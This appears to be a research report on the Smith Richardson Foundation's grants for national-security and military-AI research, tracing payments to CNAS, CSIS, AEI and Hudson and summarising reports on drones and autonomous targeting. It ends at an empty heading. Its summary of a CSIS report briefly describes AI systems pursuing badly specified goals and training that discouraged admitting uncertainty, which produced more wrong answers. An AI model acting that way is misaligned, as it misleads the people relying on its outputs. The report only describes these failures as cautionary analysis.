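# Smith Richardson Foundation grants for research on AI and national security

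## The foundation and the public records of its grants

The Smith Richardson Foundation is a private American foundation that funds research at think tanks and universities on foreign policy, defense and domestic policy. Some of that research deals with military AI, meaning AI used in weapons, targeting, intelligence, planning or command. Some deals with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, or with technological competition between the United States and China. The foundation's spending on these subjects is hard to establish because its recent tax returns list grants without saying what they are about.

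### History, leadership and programs

H. Smith Richardson and his wife, Grace Jones Richardson, set up the foundation in 1935. His father, Lunsford Richardson, had created Vicks VapoRub and founded the Vick Chemical Company, according to Grantable's *Smith Richardson Foundation Inc*, a profile in a commercial database of grantmakers. The family sold the company to Procter & Gamble in 1985. R. Randolph Richardson became the foundation's president in 1973 and supported free-market and pro-democracy causes, as well as work on defense policy. His nephew Peter L. Richardson took over in 1992.

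From 1996 to 2005, the vast majority of the foundation's nearly $170 million in grants went to educational institutions and scholars, according to *Smith Richardson Foundation*, a profile on Militarist Monitor, a website critical of US military policy. Commentators often group the foundation with conservative funders such as the Scaife and Bradley foundations, though the profile's account of its grants qualifies that view. The foundation also had close ties to the security establishment. Its governors in 2015 included Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former national security adviser, R. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, and the retired general Jack Keane.

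Peter Richardson is still chairman of the trustees but is no longer president. The foundation's tax return for 2023 lists him in both roles, and the return for 2024 lists Marin Strmecki, who also directs the foundation's programs, as president. Both lists of officers are in ProPublica's *Smith Richardson Foundation Inc*, a page in the news organization's database of nonprofit tax filings.

The Smith Richardson Foundation runs two main grant programs, one for domestic public policy and one for international security and foreign policy. Grants for research on military technology would normally fall under the international program, whose stated aim is to help the US policy community develop effective strategies. Granted AI's *International Security & Foreign Policy Program*, a listing on a grant-search site, reproduces the program's description, which mentions "great power competition" as a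 traditional challenge and "disruptive technologies" as a source of new ones. In the description, the foundation also expresses concern about an emerging alignment of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and invites new thinking on how the United States should reshape its political, military and economic instruments of power.

AI fits under "disruptive technologies", but the description does not name it. The foundation has been interested in technology since at least 2009. In the president's letter that opens the Smith Richardson Foundation's *Annual Report 2009* (2009), Peter Richardson wrote that new technologies had opened new areas of competition among states and strengthened non-state actors. He listed cyber conflict among the program's concerns, along with changes to the US military to cope with "near-peer competitors". A grant for work on Chinese military AI would have suited the program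 he described and would suit it now. The program's priorities make such grants likely, but they do not prove that the foundation made any particular one.

### Size

The foundation had total assets of $557,948,572 at the end of 2024 and made charitable disbursements of $29,547,796 that year, according to ProPublica's summary of its tax return. Grantable lists 282 grants for 2024, worth $22,921,010 in total, or about $81,000 on average. The disbursements also include other charitable spending, which can include officers' pay. They grew slowly from $23.7 million in 2011 to a peak of $31.6 million in 2022. Grantable last updated its data in June 2026 and has no return later than 2024.

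The foundation's annual report for 2020 put total assets at about $839 million at the end of that year, while the tax data show $547 million. The two sources evidently do not count the same things, so any figure for the foundation's size needs a citation.

Only part of the $22.9 million goes to security research. The 2024 grants include $5,000 to A Wider Circle, a charity in Silver Spring, Maryland, and $50,000 to the Adam J. Lewis Academy in Bridgeport, Connecticut. They also include $200,000 each to MDRC, which evaluates social programs, and Teachers College in New York. According to a profile by Granted AI, the foundation made 1,415 grants to 530 organizations from 2020 to 2024, worth $115.6 million, with a median of $50,000. About 30 percent of the grants went to organizations in Washington, DC.

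### How the foundation awards money

An applicant starts with a one-page data sheet and a concept paper of at most five or six pages (the guidelines give both limits). According to the copy of the guidelines in Granted AI's *Smith Richardson Foundation Grants*, the paper must describe the policy issue, the people involved, the research plan, the products, the timeline and the budget. If the staff like the idea, they ask for a full proposal. Requests for more than $50,000, or for several years of support, go to a regular board meeting. The foundation handles smaller requests as they come in.

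Mark Steinmeyer, the senior program officer for domestic policy, described the later stages in an undated interview for the American Economic Association. Three outside experts review each full proposal, typically a subject specialist, a methods expert and someone with a policy perspective. The applicant answers their comments. The program officer and the director of programs then decide whether to put the project before the board. The board, which meets three times a year, reads the proposal, the reviews and the reply, and makes the final decision.

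Steinmeyer spoke only for his own program, and the international side may work somewhat differently. He said that most of the proposals the foundation funds come about through networking, since his program issues no formal calls. He also said that the foundation judges every proposal by its relevance to policy, so it often turns down well-designed studies that offer little to policymakers.

The foundation runs two competitions for younger scholars. One of them, the Strategy and Policy Fellows program, funds books on foreign and military policy, international relations and security, and the history of war and diplomacy. For the 2026 round, with a deadline of June 22, the foundation offered at least three grants of $60,000 each, according to University at Albany's *Smith Richardson Foundation*, a notice to the university's researchers. It considers only single-author books, not edited volumes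 or collections of earlier articles, and gives priority to people who earned their PhD within the past seven years. Applicants must hold the doctorate by the deadline, and a law degree or MBA does not qualify. They also need a US organization to sponsor them, according to University of New Mexico's *Strategy and Policy Fellows Program*.

Doctoral students can apply for the World Politics and Statecraft Fellowship, which the foundation started in 2008. The fellowship supports dissertation research on foreign policy, international security, strategic studies and related fields, according to *Smith Richardson Foundation*, a funding notice from the Society for Nonprofits. Granted AI reports that the foundation offered up to 20 grants of $10,000 each in the 2025 round.

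The foundation does not fund individuals, according to Kindora's database profile *Smith Richardson Foundation Inc*, so its tax return would normally list a book competition fellow's $60,000 as a payment to a university or think tank. A $60,000 entry may therefore indicate a fellow at that institution, but the foundation also makes ordinary grants of about that size.

### What annual reports show

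The foundation's annual reports explain the purpose of its grants better than the other public records do. Each entry in the 2009 report gives the recipient, a project title and an amount, usually followed by a short description that names the researchers and the expected product. One entry records a $62,500 grant to the University of California, San Diego, for a project titled "The Grand Strategy of China's Military-Technological Ascendancy". Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist on the Chinese defense industry, was to write a book on China's innovation in military technology and what it meant for Chinese military power and foreign policy.

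Other grants that year covered related subjects. The Cyber Conflict Studies Association received $234,845 for a research program, led by James Mulvenon, to apply ideas such as deterrence, escalation and war termination to conflict in cyberspace. The United States Cyber Consequences Unit received $75,000 for a handbook by Scott Borg on the economic and strategic risks of cyberattacks. At the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Douglas Paal and Michael Swaine received $150,000 to compare the military power of China and Japan. No entry in the report's main list of international security grants mentions AI or autonomous weapons, which is unsurprising for 2009 and is not evidence about the foundation's later grants.

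An annual report describes planned work, so an entry proves that the foundation approved money for a stated purpose, but not that the researcher finished the book or kept to the subject.

The foundation continued to publish annual reports through at least the 2020 report, and it also shows past grants on its website. Granted AI mentions two of these, one to the American Enterprise Institute for analysis of the crisis in the Middle East and one to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies for work on federal cybersecurity planning, cooperation between government and business, and international cyber challenges. The cybersecurity grant fits the program's interest in disruptive technologies, but its description does not mention AI, and the recipient's other work is not enough reason to count the grant as AI research.

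### What tax filings show

Every US private foundation files a yearly return, Form 990-PF, which lists each grant's recipient, amount and a brief statement of purpose. For the Smith Richardson Foundation, the purpose line is nearly useless because it reads "general operating support" for every grant that Grantable and Kindora reproduce, whether the recipient is a school in Bridgeport or a defense think tank in Washington. The term normally means money that a recipient may spend on any of its work. If the foundation had used the same wording for Cheung's grant, the filing would show $62,500 to a university in California, with no mention of China or technology.

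Most of the evidence suggests that the foundation funds specific projects, although Kindora takes the wording at face value and concludes that it prefers to support institutions over one-off projects. In its guidelines, the foundation asks for a named investigator, a timeline, products and a budget, and nearly all the entries in the 2009 report describe a particular project or publication. The amounts also look like project budgets. In the latest batch of grants, Stanford received $374,317 and $299,999, and the Institute for the Study of War received $321,750, $300,000 and $196,710. An institution that wanted help with its running costs would be unlikely to need three separate grants in one year. The phrase is probably a bookkeeping habit, at least for the research grants, though it may well be accurate for some of the small gifts to local charities.

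A tax filing can prove that the foundation paid an institution a certain sum, but its purpose line cannot establish whether the money supported AI research. The filing also does not show which of the foundation's two main programs funded a recipient such as Stanford, whose scholars could apply to either.

Grant databases add another error because they give different years for the same grants. Kindora lists under 2025 the same grants that Granted AI lists under 2024, including $400,000 to the American Foreign Policy Council and the $374,317 to Stanford. Yet the totals Kindora shows beside them for assets, revenue and expenses match ProPublica's for 2024. Grantexec's profile, *Smith Richardson Foundation Inc*, has a similar shift in dates, and Granted AI has a larger one for the chairman's pay.

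| Figure | Year in ProPublica's data | Year in another database |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets of $557.9 million | 2024 | 2025 (Kindora) |
| Total assets of $517.8 million | 2022 | 2023 (Grantexec) |
| Chairman's pay of $689,946 | 2022 | 2024 (Granted AI) |

The one-year shifts probably arise because a foundation files its return the year after the one it covers, and some databases use the filing year. Someone who took the 2024 grants from one database and the 2025 grants from another would count the same payments twice and wrongly conclude that the foundation had renewed its support for every grantee. The year on the return itself is the correct one to use, and it places these grants in 2024.

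### What funding credits show

A funding credit is the sentence in a report or book that names who paid for it. For research on AI, it is often the best evidence of what the foundation funded, because it appears in the finished work, where readers can see the subject. But a credit seldom gives the amount or, when it names several funders, each one's share. A think tank may also thank a foundation for supporting a whole program of which the report is a small part. A missing credit is weak evidence that the foundation did not fund a work, since tax filings do not show which publications a grant helped pay for.

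The main Washington recipients receive several grants a year, which makes it hard to match a report's funding credit to a particular payment. The 2024 grants include at least three to the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, and at least seven to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, all with the same purpose line. If a report on military AI from either institution names the foundation as its funder, the reader still can't tell which payment funded it or whether the money arrived in an earlier year. Multi-year grants make this harder because the foundation may pay them in installments.

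The filings alone are not enough to compute the foundation's total giving for AI. Adding up the grants whose subject and amount are both on record, in an annual report or in a statement by the foundation or the recipient, gives a minimum. The only maximum available from the filings is the foundation's total giving for the year, which was $22.9 million in 2024 and included money for the school in Bridgeport.

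## The Center for a New American Security

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a bipartisan think tank in Washington that publishes widely on military AI and drones. No funding credit found so far in its work on either subject names the Smith Richardson Foundation, and the clearest credits in its AI work name other donors.

### The grants

The foundation made 13 grants to CNAS from 2020 to 2024, worth $2,122,946 in total, according to Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, a profile compiled from funders' tax returns. Three came in 2024, for $250,000, $205,652 and $200,000, a total of $655,652. Two more, for $200,000 and $169,103, came in 2023. That leaves $1,098,191 for the eight grants from 2020 to 2022. The stated purpose of all five grants from 2023 and 2024 is "general operating support", the foundation's usual wording.

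The 13 grants average about $163,000, more than three times the foundation's median grant. Two of the amounts, $205,652 and $169,103, look like project budgets, but the subject of the research can't be inferred from them.

A second source is broadly consistent with these sums. InfluenceWatch's profile *Center for a New American Security*, published by the conservative Capital Research Center, lists the foundation among donors of $500,000 or more in fiscal year 2020, along with the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman, the Quadrivium Foundation and the US State Department. The foundation's grants from 2020 to 2022 average about $366,000 a year, so either its 2020 grants were unusually large or CNAS counted a multi-year award in full at the start, as charities often do.

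The foundation ranks second among the 32 grantmakers in Grantable's profile and supplied about 17 percent of the $12.2 million they gave. Its share of CNAS's whole budget must be smaller, because Grantable uses returns that companies and government departments do not file. Northrop Grumman and the State Department are missing from the profile's list of the largest funders.

### What the purpose lines establish

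Several other funders describe their grants to CNAS more fully, as these entries from Grantable's profile show.

| Funder | Year | Amount | Purpose line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | 2024 | $1,918,660 | AI policy and governance |
| Carnegie Corporation | 2024 | $505,000 | For a project on US-China competition in emerging technologies |
| Smith Richardson Foundation | 2024 | $655,652 (three grants) | General operating support |
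| Founders Pledge | 2024 | $156,774 | Fund charitable activities |
| Carnegie Corporation | 2023 | $100,000 | For Track II dialogues among nuclear weapon possessor states on AI and international security |
| Founders Pledge | 2023 | $100,000 | To support the one-year project on understanding an international autonomous incidents agreement |

Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Identical purpose lines show that the $1.9 million and another $1,533,869 in 2023 were for work on AI. They don't show which reports the money paid for or how much of the work concerned the military.

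The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large grantmaking foundation, named a project and a rivalry in describing its $505,000 grant to CNAS, but did not mention AI. The phrase "emerging technologies" probably includes AI, though it could also mean quantum computing, which Carnegie named in a separate $112,500 grant to CNAS the same year. The larger grant therefore counts as support for research on technology competition with China, but not as AI spending. Carnegie stated that its 2023 grant was for Track II dialogues on AI, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries.

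Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, listed a grant to CNAS with the purpose "Fund charitable activities", which is as vague as "general operating support". But Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* describes a $156,770 grant to help the US government detect and respond to threats from advanced AI. The two amounts differ by four dollars and almost certainly refer to the same grant. A grant with a vague stated purpose can therefore fund an AI project, so the Smith Richardson Foundation's wording does not rule out AI research at CNAS.

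Identifying the subject of the Founders Pledge grant required a second document. For a Smith Richardson Foundation grant, the equivalent document would be an entry in the foundation's annual report or on its website. Some funders publish much more. Open Philanthropy, which recommended a $260,000 grant to CNAS for work by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, published a page listing what the money would pay for: a workshop, about four speeches and a revised manuscript on the risks of advanced technology, including AI.

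Without such a document, none of the foundation's money at CNAS can be shown to have gone to AI. The most that could have gone to AI is the full $2,122,946, which is surely too high because CNAS works on much else. For example, its *Featured Reports* includes recent studies of munitions purchases and the US veteran population.

### Credits in the AI and drone reports

CNAS's largest body of AI work is a project that spans four of its research programs. The project's page, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, credits Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, with funding it. The project covers the safety of US military AI and Chinese decision-making on AI, both of which would also suit the Smith Richardson Foundation's international program. Coefficient Giving advises Good Ventures on its grants, so this credit and the "AI policy and governance" purpose line probably refer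 to the same money. The CNAS report *Red Lines* also credits Coefficient Giving, while *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (CNAS, 2025) credits Founders Pledge.

The project page lists two reports on military AI and autonomy, *Safe and Effective* and *Lessons in Learning*, as further reading. The same list includes a Netflix documentary, so it is weak evidence of who funded the reports.

The credits in the drone reports are less specific. *Countering the Swarm* (CNAS, 2025), a report on defenses against drones, acknowledges "general support to the Defense Program" and help from the company Obviant with the budget analysis. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) uses the same phrase and names no donor.

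This evidence doesn't show that the foundation funded either report, although that phrase resembles the foundation's "general operating support" and some of its money may well have reached the Defense Program. The foundation uses its phrase for every recipient, and other donors also give CNAS general support. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, gave $100,000 under that label in 2024. The Bockus Brown Family Foundation gave $25,000 for "developing national security and defense policies", which describes the Defense Program more closely than anything in the Smith Richardson filings. Corporate gifts could have helped too.

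In *Battlefield Singularity*, an early study of Chinese military thinking on AI, Kania (2017) thanks colleagues and outside readers but no funder. The report predates the grants in Grantable's profile. CNAS may have paid for it from general funds, or nobody may have thought to credit a funder.

### Work whose funding is still unclear

The web summaries of several of CNAS's best-known works on AI and drones do not name a funder. CNAS usually credits funders in the acknowledgments of the full report, so the funding cannot be determined from the summaries alone. CNAS produced these works while it was receiving grants from the foundation, but they cannot be counted as foundation-funded without a credit.

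In *Evolution Not Revolution*, one of two 2024 reports from a project on drones and great-power competition, Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs CNAS's Defense Program, examined drone warfare in Ukraine up to August 2023. She used published reports, social media videos and confidential interviews with US and NATO officials. She treated the videos cautiously because almost all showed successful strikes, which made it impossible to estimate how often drones missed. Pettyjohn concluded that drones had transformed the battlefield without revolutionizing war. Humans still piloted most drones, and although both sides claimed to use AI to improve targeting, she thought its use was probably limited.

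The companion report, CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), examines how drones might affect a war over Taiwan. CNAS built a dataset of countries' attempts to acquire military drones from 1995 to 2023 and compared recent wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. It also ran a tabletop exercise, a structured discussion in which players make decisions for the sides in an imagined conflict, to develop new ways of using drones around Taiwan. The report found that China was better placed than the United States or Taiwan to use drones in an invasion. One reason was distance, since US forces would need drones with much longer ranges than those used in Ukraine, and longer-range drones cost more. One of the report's recommendations was that the United States buy autonomous kamikaze drones to attack Chinese ships.

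*Hellscape for Taiwan*, which has the "general support" credit, proposes how Taiwan's own forces could address the problem. Pettyjohn and Campbell divide the approach to the island into four layers. From about 80 to 40 kilometers offshore, long-range drones would damage Chinese ships and use up their defensive missiles. Closer in, sea mines would slow the landing craft and expose them to attack drones. Short-range drones would cover the last five kilometers and the beaches. The plan needs drones that still work when China jams communications and GPS. Pettyjohn and Campbell present it as a starting concept and acknowledge that it needs testing.

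The report closest to the foundation's stated interests is CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), by Jacob Stokes, Alexander Sullivan and Noah Greene. They identified five ways military AI could make war between the United States and China more likely, including faster or distorted decision-making and the use of autonomous systems. They recommended narrow limits on China's military AI, continued investment in US capabilities, and talks with Beijing on reducing risks.

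Stokes (2024) partly adapted their work for testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In the web version of the testimony, CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), he also said that he drew on technical insights from colleagues in CNAS's AI Safety and Stability Project. Greene had worked as a research assistant on that project. Its name and subject suggest that it preceded the project that now credits Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is therefore a plausible funder of the 2023 report, though staff connections are weaker evidence than a funding credit.

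CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), part of the same series, covers AI and nuclear weapons in the rivalry between the United States, China and Russia. Carnegie's 2023 grant for dialogues among nuclear powers has a similar subject, so a reader matching topics could easily assign the report to the wrong funder. The grant's purpose line does not mention a report.

The same uncertainty applies to *Behind the Front Line*, a 2026 report on using AI agents across the Pentagon, and to two works by individual authors. *More than Half the Battle* (Dougherty, 2021) covers information and command in a new American way of war. *Four Battlegrounds* (Scharre, 2023) argues that data, computing power, talent and institutions will decide the international struggle over AI. Paul Scharre is CNAS's executive vice president, but a grant to CNAS does not show who supported his book. CNAS also held an event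 on *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, a book about US military drones, but this does not show that the foundation paid for CNAS's own drone research.

### The dispute over donor influence

Critics often argue that donors shape think tanks' findings. A donor can do this without editing a report, by funding some subjects and not others or by choosing scholars who already share its outlook. Scholars who hope for another grant may also avoid conclusions that would annoy the donor.

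In its policy on intellectual independence, CNAS says that it keeps sole editorial control over its research, takes no institutional positions and publishes a list of its donors every year. It accepts each contribution on the written condition that it keeps full control of any content the contribution helps fund. It generally refuses anonymous gifts, with occasional exceptions for individuals.

If CNAS follows the policy, a donor can't rewrite a report, but the policy does much less to limit donors' influence over the choice of subjects and authors. CNAS also promises to use donors' money "in accordance with their wishes", which is normal for a charity but lets a donor decide which questions get studied. The Danzig grant is an example of a funder selecting existing work. His manuscript was already in draft when Open Philanthropy recommended the money, so the funder could see much of the argument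 before deciding to support it. Nothing in the grant description suggests that Open Philanthropy changed his views, but its money helped them reach a larger audience.

Unlike Northrop Grumman, the Smith Richardson Foundation sells no weapons, so any influence it has would more likely be on the research's general outlook. The foundation's international program treats great-power competition as a major challenge, and CNAS's Defense Program works to preserve US military superiority over China. That agreement is poor evidence of influence, since the foundation may have chosen CNAS because they already agreed.

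The foundation's files probably contain better evidence. Someone with access to the applicants' concept papers and proposals could compare the conclusions an author expected with those in the finished report, and check whether they changed after contact with the foundation. The objection would be much stronger if the record of later grants showed that authors who questioned the case for military competition with China lost funding more often than equally productive colleagues.

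Outsiders can attempt a rougher test by comparing reports on the same question with different funders, though they would also need to allow for help other than cash. In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, Pettyjohn and Campbell thank a Taiwanese research institute for guidance and for facilitating their research trip to Taiwan, and they recommend that Taiwan spend more on locally built drones. The recommendation may be sound, since a besieged island has good reason to make its own weapons, but readers should know about the trip, and Pettyjohn and Campbell disclose it in the acknowledgments. They do not say there who gave the "general support", so readers cannot tell whether to count the report as work the foundation funded in such a comparison.

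## CSIS, the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute

In 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that works mainly on foreign and security policy, published a report on military AI that credits the Smith Richardson Foundation with funding it. The foundation also gives regularly to two other Washington think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and the Hudson Institute, but the grant records do not connect any of that money to AI.

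### The grants

CSIS received at least seven grants from the foundation in 2024, ranging from $175,000 to $300,000 and totaling $1,639,283. Kindora lists only the foundation's 50 largest grants, so CSIS may also have received smaller ones. The seven grants made up about 7 percent of the foundation's giving that year and were worth two and a half times what CNAS received.

| Grants from the foundation | CSIS | AEI | Hudson |
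|---|---|---|---|
| Total, 2020–2024 | $7 million | $3.4 million | $2.5 million |
| Identified for 2024 | $1,639,283 (seven grants) | $628,000 (five grants) | $291,940 (two grants) |
| Largest identified for 2022 | $267,300 | $325,200 | $250,000 |

The five-year totals are from Granted AI, which counts at least 44 grants to CSIS. The 2022 amounts are from Grantexec, which dates them a year late. All the itemized grants have the foundation's usual purpose line.

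CSIS's donor list, *Foundation and Nonprofit*, places the Smith Richardson Foundation in the top band, for donors of $250,000 or more. The 17 other donors in that band include the Open Society Foundations and the Sarah Scaife Foundation, which have very different politics. According to CSIS's *Our Donors*, the list covers October 2024 to September 2025, so it overlaps with the 2024 tax year by only three months. The list confirms that the Smith Richardson Foundation is a major donor, but it doesn't confirm the $1.64 million figure.

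The foundation's place on the list also does not suggest that it pays for CSIS's AI research in general. The Wadhwani Foundation is in the same band, and CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence* page includes a Wadhwani AI Center among the related programs.

### A report on AI in war

*Artificial Intelligence and War* (Kuntz, 2025) is the CSIS report credited to the foundation's funding. Carol Kuntz worked in the Department of Defense for more than 30 years and is now an adjunct fellow in CSIS's Strategic Technologies Program. In the funding credit on the report's page, CSIS says the foundation's support made the report possible and names no other funder. Kuntz also thanks Marin Strmecki, the foundation's president, and Chris Griffin, whom ProPublica lists as a senior program officer. They probably handled the grant.

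The credit does not give an amount, so it is unclear which of the foundation's payments to CSIS funded the report.

According to Kuntz, the United States has planned since the Cold War to deter regional wars by keeping some forces abroad and sending many more in a crisis. The plan depends on aircraft carriers, ports, airfields and camps, which China can now attack with long-range precision missiles. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the United States spent months moving troops to the Persian Gulf. Kuntz argues that a capable enemy could now prevent such a buildup, and that US reinforcements might arrive after the decisive battles.

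Part of her solution is a "sensor and firing network", an AI system that would cover a whole battlefield or theater of war. It would identify enemy targets, assign a weapon to each and fire. A human operator could give the order to fire, or commanders could authorize the system in advance to fire by itself under certain conditions.

Kuntz illustrates the need for speed with a thought experiment about the Fulda Gap, an expected route for a Soviet-led invasion of West Germany. Suppose NATO had kept no large force there and Warsaw Pact tanks had to drive 100 miles to reach the border, roughly the distance from mainland China to Taiwan. NATO could not have moved heavy forces into place in time, but a network that quickly found every tank and assigned a missile to it might have stopped the invasion. Human operators might be too slow against a large force, so she wants to keep autonomous firing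 as an option.

Her main real-world example is Israel's Iron Dome, which tracks incoming missiles and automatically fires interceptors at those heading for populated areas. It reportedly stops 90 percent of them. But it covers a limited area, and a large enough attack would overwhelm it. Its interceptors are also expensive, at an estimated $40,000 to $60,000 each. In one exchange with Hezbollah, the defense cost ten times as much as the attack.

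Iron Dome is weak evidence that a theater-wide network would work, because finding camouflaged vehicles on the ground is a different and probably harder task than tracking missiles in flight. Kuntz acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated a responsible network on that scale. She adds that the United States would need far more precision munitions.

### How the algorithms could fail

Kuntz mainly argues that the Department of Defense cannot yet predict how well such a system would perform. She distinguishes accuracy from robustness. An algorithm is accurate if it works for a particular use on a particular day, for example by identifying enemy tanks and nothing else. It is robust if it would also work in a similar but not identical situation in the future. Soldiers in the field need accuracy, but senior officials deciding whether to authorize a system before a battle need evidence of robustness.

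Some errors come from training data. Kuntz imagines an algorithm trained to find Russian forces using photographs of their winter exercises. The invasion comes in spring, when the trees have leaves and the Russians have camouflaged their tanks, so the algorithm performs worse. Such a gradual mismatch between training data and the real world is called drift. Training on heat signatures and metal content as well as images would help, but the algorithm might still not tell the two sides apart if both used Russian tanks.

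An enemy can also corrupt the data deliberately. Kuntz gives the example of a missile that always feints to the right in tests, so that American algorithms learn to expect it. Just before a war, the enemy reprograms the missile to feint left. Many businesses already measure drift and correct it with newer data, but an enemy would keep changing its methods.

Other errors depend on the type of algorithm. Kuntz recommends keeping generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, out of targeting and other sensitive uses because it makes errors at random. She cites a study in which training a chatbot on human preferences made it give more wrong answers, because people disliked the answer "I don't know" and the training discouraged it. She would allow generative AI to screen material for intelligence analysts who know its weaknesses. She made this judgment in June 2025 and expected it to change as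 the technology improved.

Reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm works out the best strategy for reaching a goal, has a different weakness: if the programmers specify the goal badly, the algorithm may pursue something they did not intend. Kuntz suggests making it check with a human at regular points, or limiting where and how long it operates. An instruction as broad as killing members of the opposing military would be far too dangerous.

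Combining algorithms can make small errors larger. In another of her examples, experienced soldiers who have served only in villages with many guerrillas label pictures of household items as suspicious or harmless. An algorithm trained on their labels then guides a search of a village with few guerrillas and flags ordinary objects as threats. If the soldiers searching the village are tired or inexperienced, villagers could be killed because of the mistake.

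The people who use the system can also introduce errors. Kuntz describes an experiment in which a fire alarm went off while a robot was giving people a tour of a building. Most followed the robot into smoky hallways despite clearly marked exits beside them. People may also accept an algorithm's answer only when it agrees with what they already believe. Kuntz cites research on US judges, who were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for Black defendants.

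These examples are good reasons to test military algorithms carefully, but they do not show how often such algorithms fail. Some are hypothetical, others come from civilian research, and none gives the error rate of a US weapon. This lack of data is partly Kuntz's point, since she found no sign of department-wide measures of accuracy. However, she relied on public information, and the department may have classified work that would change her conclusion. She acknowledges that some individual programs have excellent measures.

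### Recommendations to the Pentagon

Kuntz wants the secretary of defense to give selected combatant commanders, the senior officers who plan and fight wars, their own money and authority to buy AI, related communications and small platforms such as drones. The commanders would include at least the heads of Special Operations Command, Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. They could request officers by name, hire outside experts and waive some rules on encryption and classification. They would test their ideas in wargames, and after two to four years the secretary would decide whether they should keep the new powers.

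During the same period, the commanders and a reorganized Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon's central AI office, would develop competing tools for predicting how algorithms perform. The secretary would then choose the best ones for the whole department. Kuntz also recommends adding leading academic AI experts to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on national security.

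She proposes requiring the secretary to separately approve the riskiest algorithms in the rules of engagement for each operation. This would apply to any algorithm used for time-sensitive targeting or firing, even if a human supervised it. It would not apply to software that searches video for possible roadside bombs, if analysts had time to review the results.

The plan is meant to speed up AI adoption and make it safer, but these aims partly conflict. Kuntz says the military should not use AI targeting until it has the necessary tools, but the department might not settle on a common set for four years. If the danger from China is as urgent as she argues, commanders will want to use their systems earlier. They would also be testing systems they had developed themselves, and good results would help them keep their budgets. The rival office and the secretary's approval would reduce this problem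 if the office had enough expertise and access to challenge a four-star commander's results.

### The disagreement over autonomous firing

Kuntz opposes new international rules that would require a human to select each target and decide to fire. She agrees with the US government that the existing law of war, which requires proportionality, humanity and distinction between soldiers and civilians, should govern these weapons. Requiring human decisions would slow the network and might let an enemy move its forces or fire first.

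Humanitarian critics reply that the use of force depends on context, which algorithms may not account for. An algorithm might correctly classify someone as a legitimate target but miss that the person is a child. Kuntz accepts much of this criticism. She supports a presumption against targeting people and wants especially thorough vetting of any algorithm that would target them. She also takes seriously the danger that fast systems would push two countries into a war neither wants because each fears being attacked first.

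Kuntz's best argument against relying on human supervision is that it may be ineffective, because an operator watching a network handle hundreds of targets under extreme time pressure would have little chance to check each decision. But critics could use the same point to argue against building the network at all. Her answer is to have officials make the decision earlier, when they have time to think. For that to work, they would need to know how the algorithm will behave in a future battle, which she says nobody can reliably predict.

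The report fits the foundation's interest in great-power competition and disruptive technologies. It favors an ambitious weapons network but warns that the Pentagon is not ready to use one, and some supporters of military AI would not welcome those conclusions. This is too little evidence to show whether the foundation influenced the argument.

The funding credit covers only Kuntz's report. CSIS has also published *Seven Critical Technologies for Winning the Next War* (2023) and *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024), but their funders would have to be identified from the credits in each.

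### The American Enterprise Institute

AEI received five grants from the foundation in 2024, for $270,000, $200,000, $78,000, $60,000 and $20,000, according to Grantable. The grant records do not tie any of them to AI. One may be the grant the foundation lists on its website for work on the Middle East crisis.

AEI also does a lot of research on economics, education and other domestic subjects, so some of the money may have come from the foundation's domestic program. A guess about the subject of a grant is therefore more likely to be wrong for AEI than for CSIS. The $60,000 grant may have been a Strategy and Policy Fellows award.

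### The Hudson Institute

The foundation gave Hudson 12 grants worth $1,885,141 from 2022 to 2024, according to Grantable's profile *Hudson Institute Inc*. The two identified for 2024 were for $173,800 and $118,140. The foundation was Hudson's fifth-largest funder in the profile and supplied about 7 percent of the $25.7 million recorded.

Several of Hudson's other funders named a project in their returns. For example, the Sarah Scaife Foundation gave $100,000 in 2024 for the Keystone Defense Initiative, and Good Ventures gave $2.6 million for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. Good Ventures also gave CNAS money for AI policy in the same year, so a donor that funds AI research at one think tank may fund something different at another. Smith Richardson's support for Kuntz's report at CSIS is therefore not evidence that its grants to Hudson or AEI were for AI.

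The foundation was already a regular donor to both institutions in the early 2010s. Powerbase's *Smith Richardson Foundation*, a wiki page that draws on the foundation's tax returns, gives these yearly sums:

| Year | AEI | Hudson |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Not listed | $396,000 |
| 2011 | $755,000 | $186,485 |
| 2012 | $155,100 | $749,495 |
| 2013 | Misprinted | $505,000 |
| 2014 | $298,950 | $596,669 |
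| 2015 | $393,350 | $997,764 |

Hudson's grants over these six years totaled $3,431,413. The yearly amounts varied widely, which also suggests that the foundation was paying for separate projects, but the page does not list them.

In 2020 Hudson hosted a discussion of AI in special operations with General Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command. The discussion covered work by Richard Shultz, a professor at Tufts University. Hudson did not necessarily sponsor Shultz's research, and any Smith Richardson grant for it could have gone to Tufts. A search for such a grant should include the foundation's payments to Tufts and the acknowledgments in Shultz's publications.

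## Books and university research on drones, autonomy and technology competition

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and an Air Force Reserve officer, thanks the Smith Richardson Foundation for helping to fund *The Remote Revolution*, his 2025 book on drones in crises between states. The foundation's support was apparently a single $7,500 fellowship that he won as a doctoral student. The book is mainly about remotely piloted aircraft, so it bears on autonomous weapons only indirectly.

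### The fellowship and the other funders

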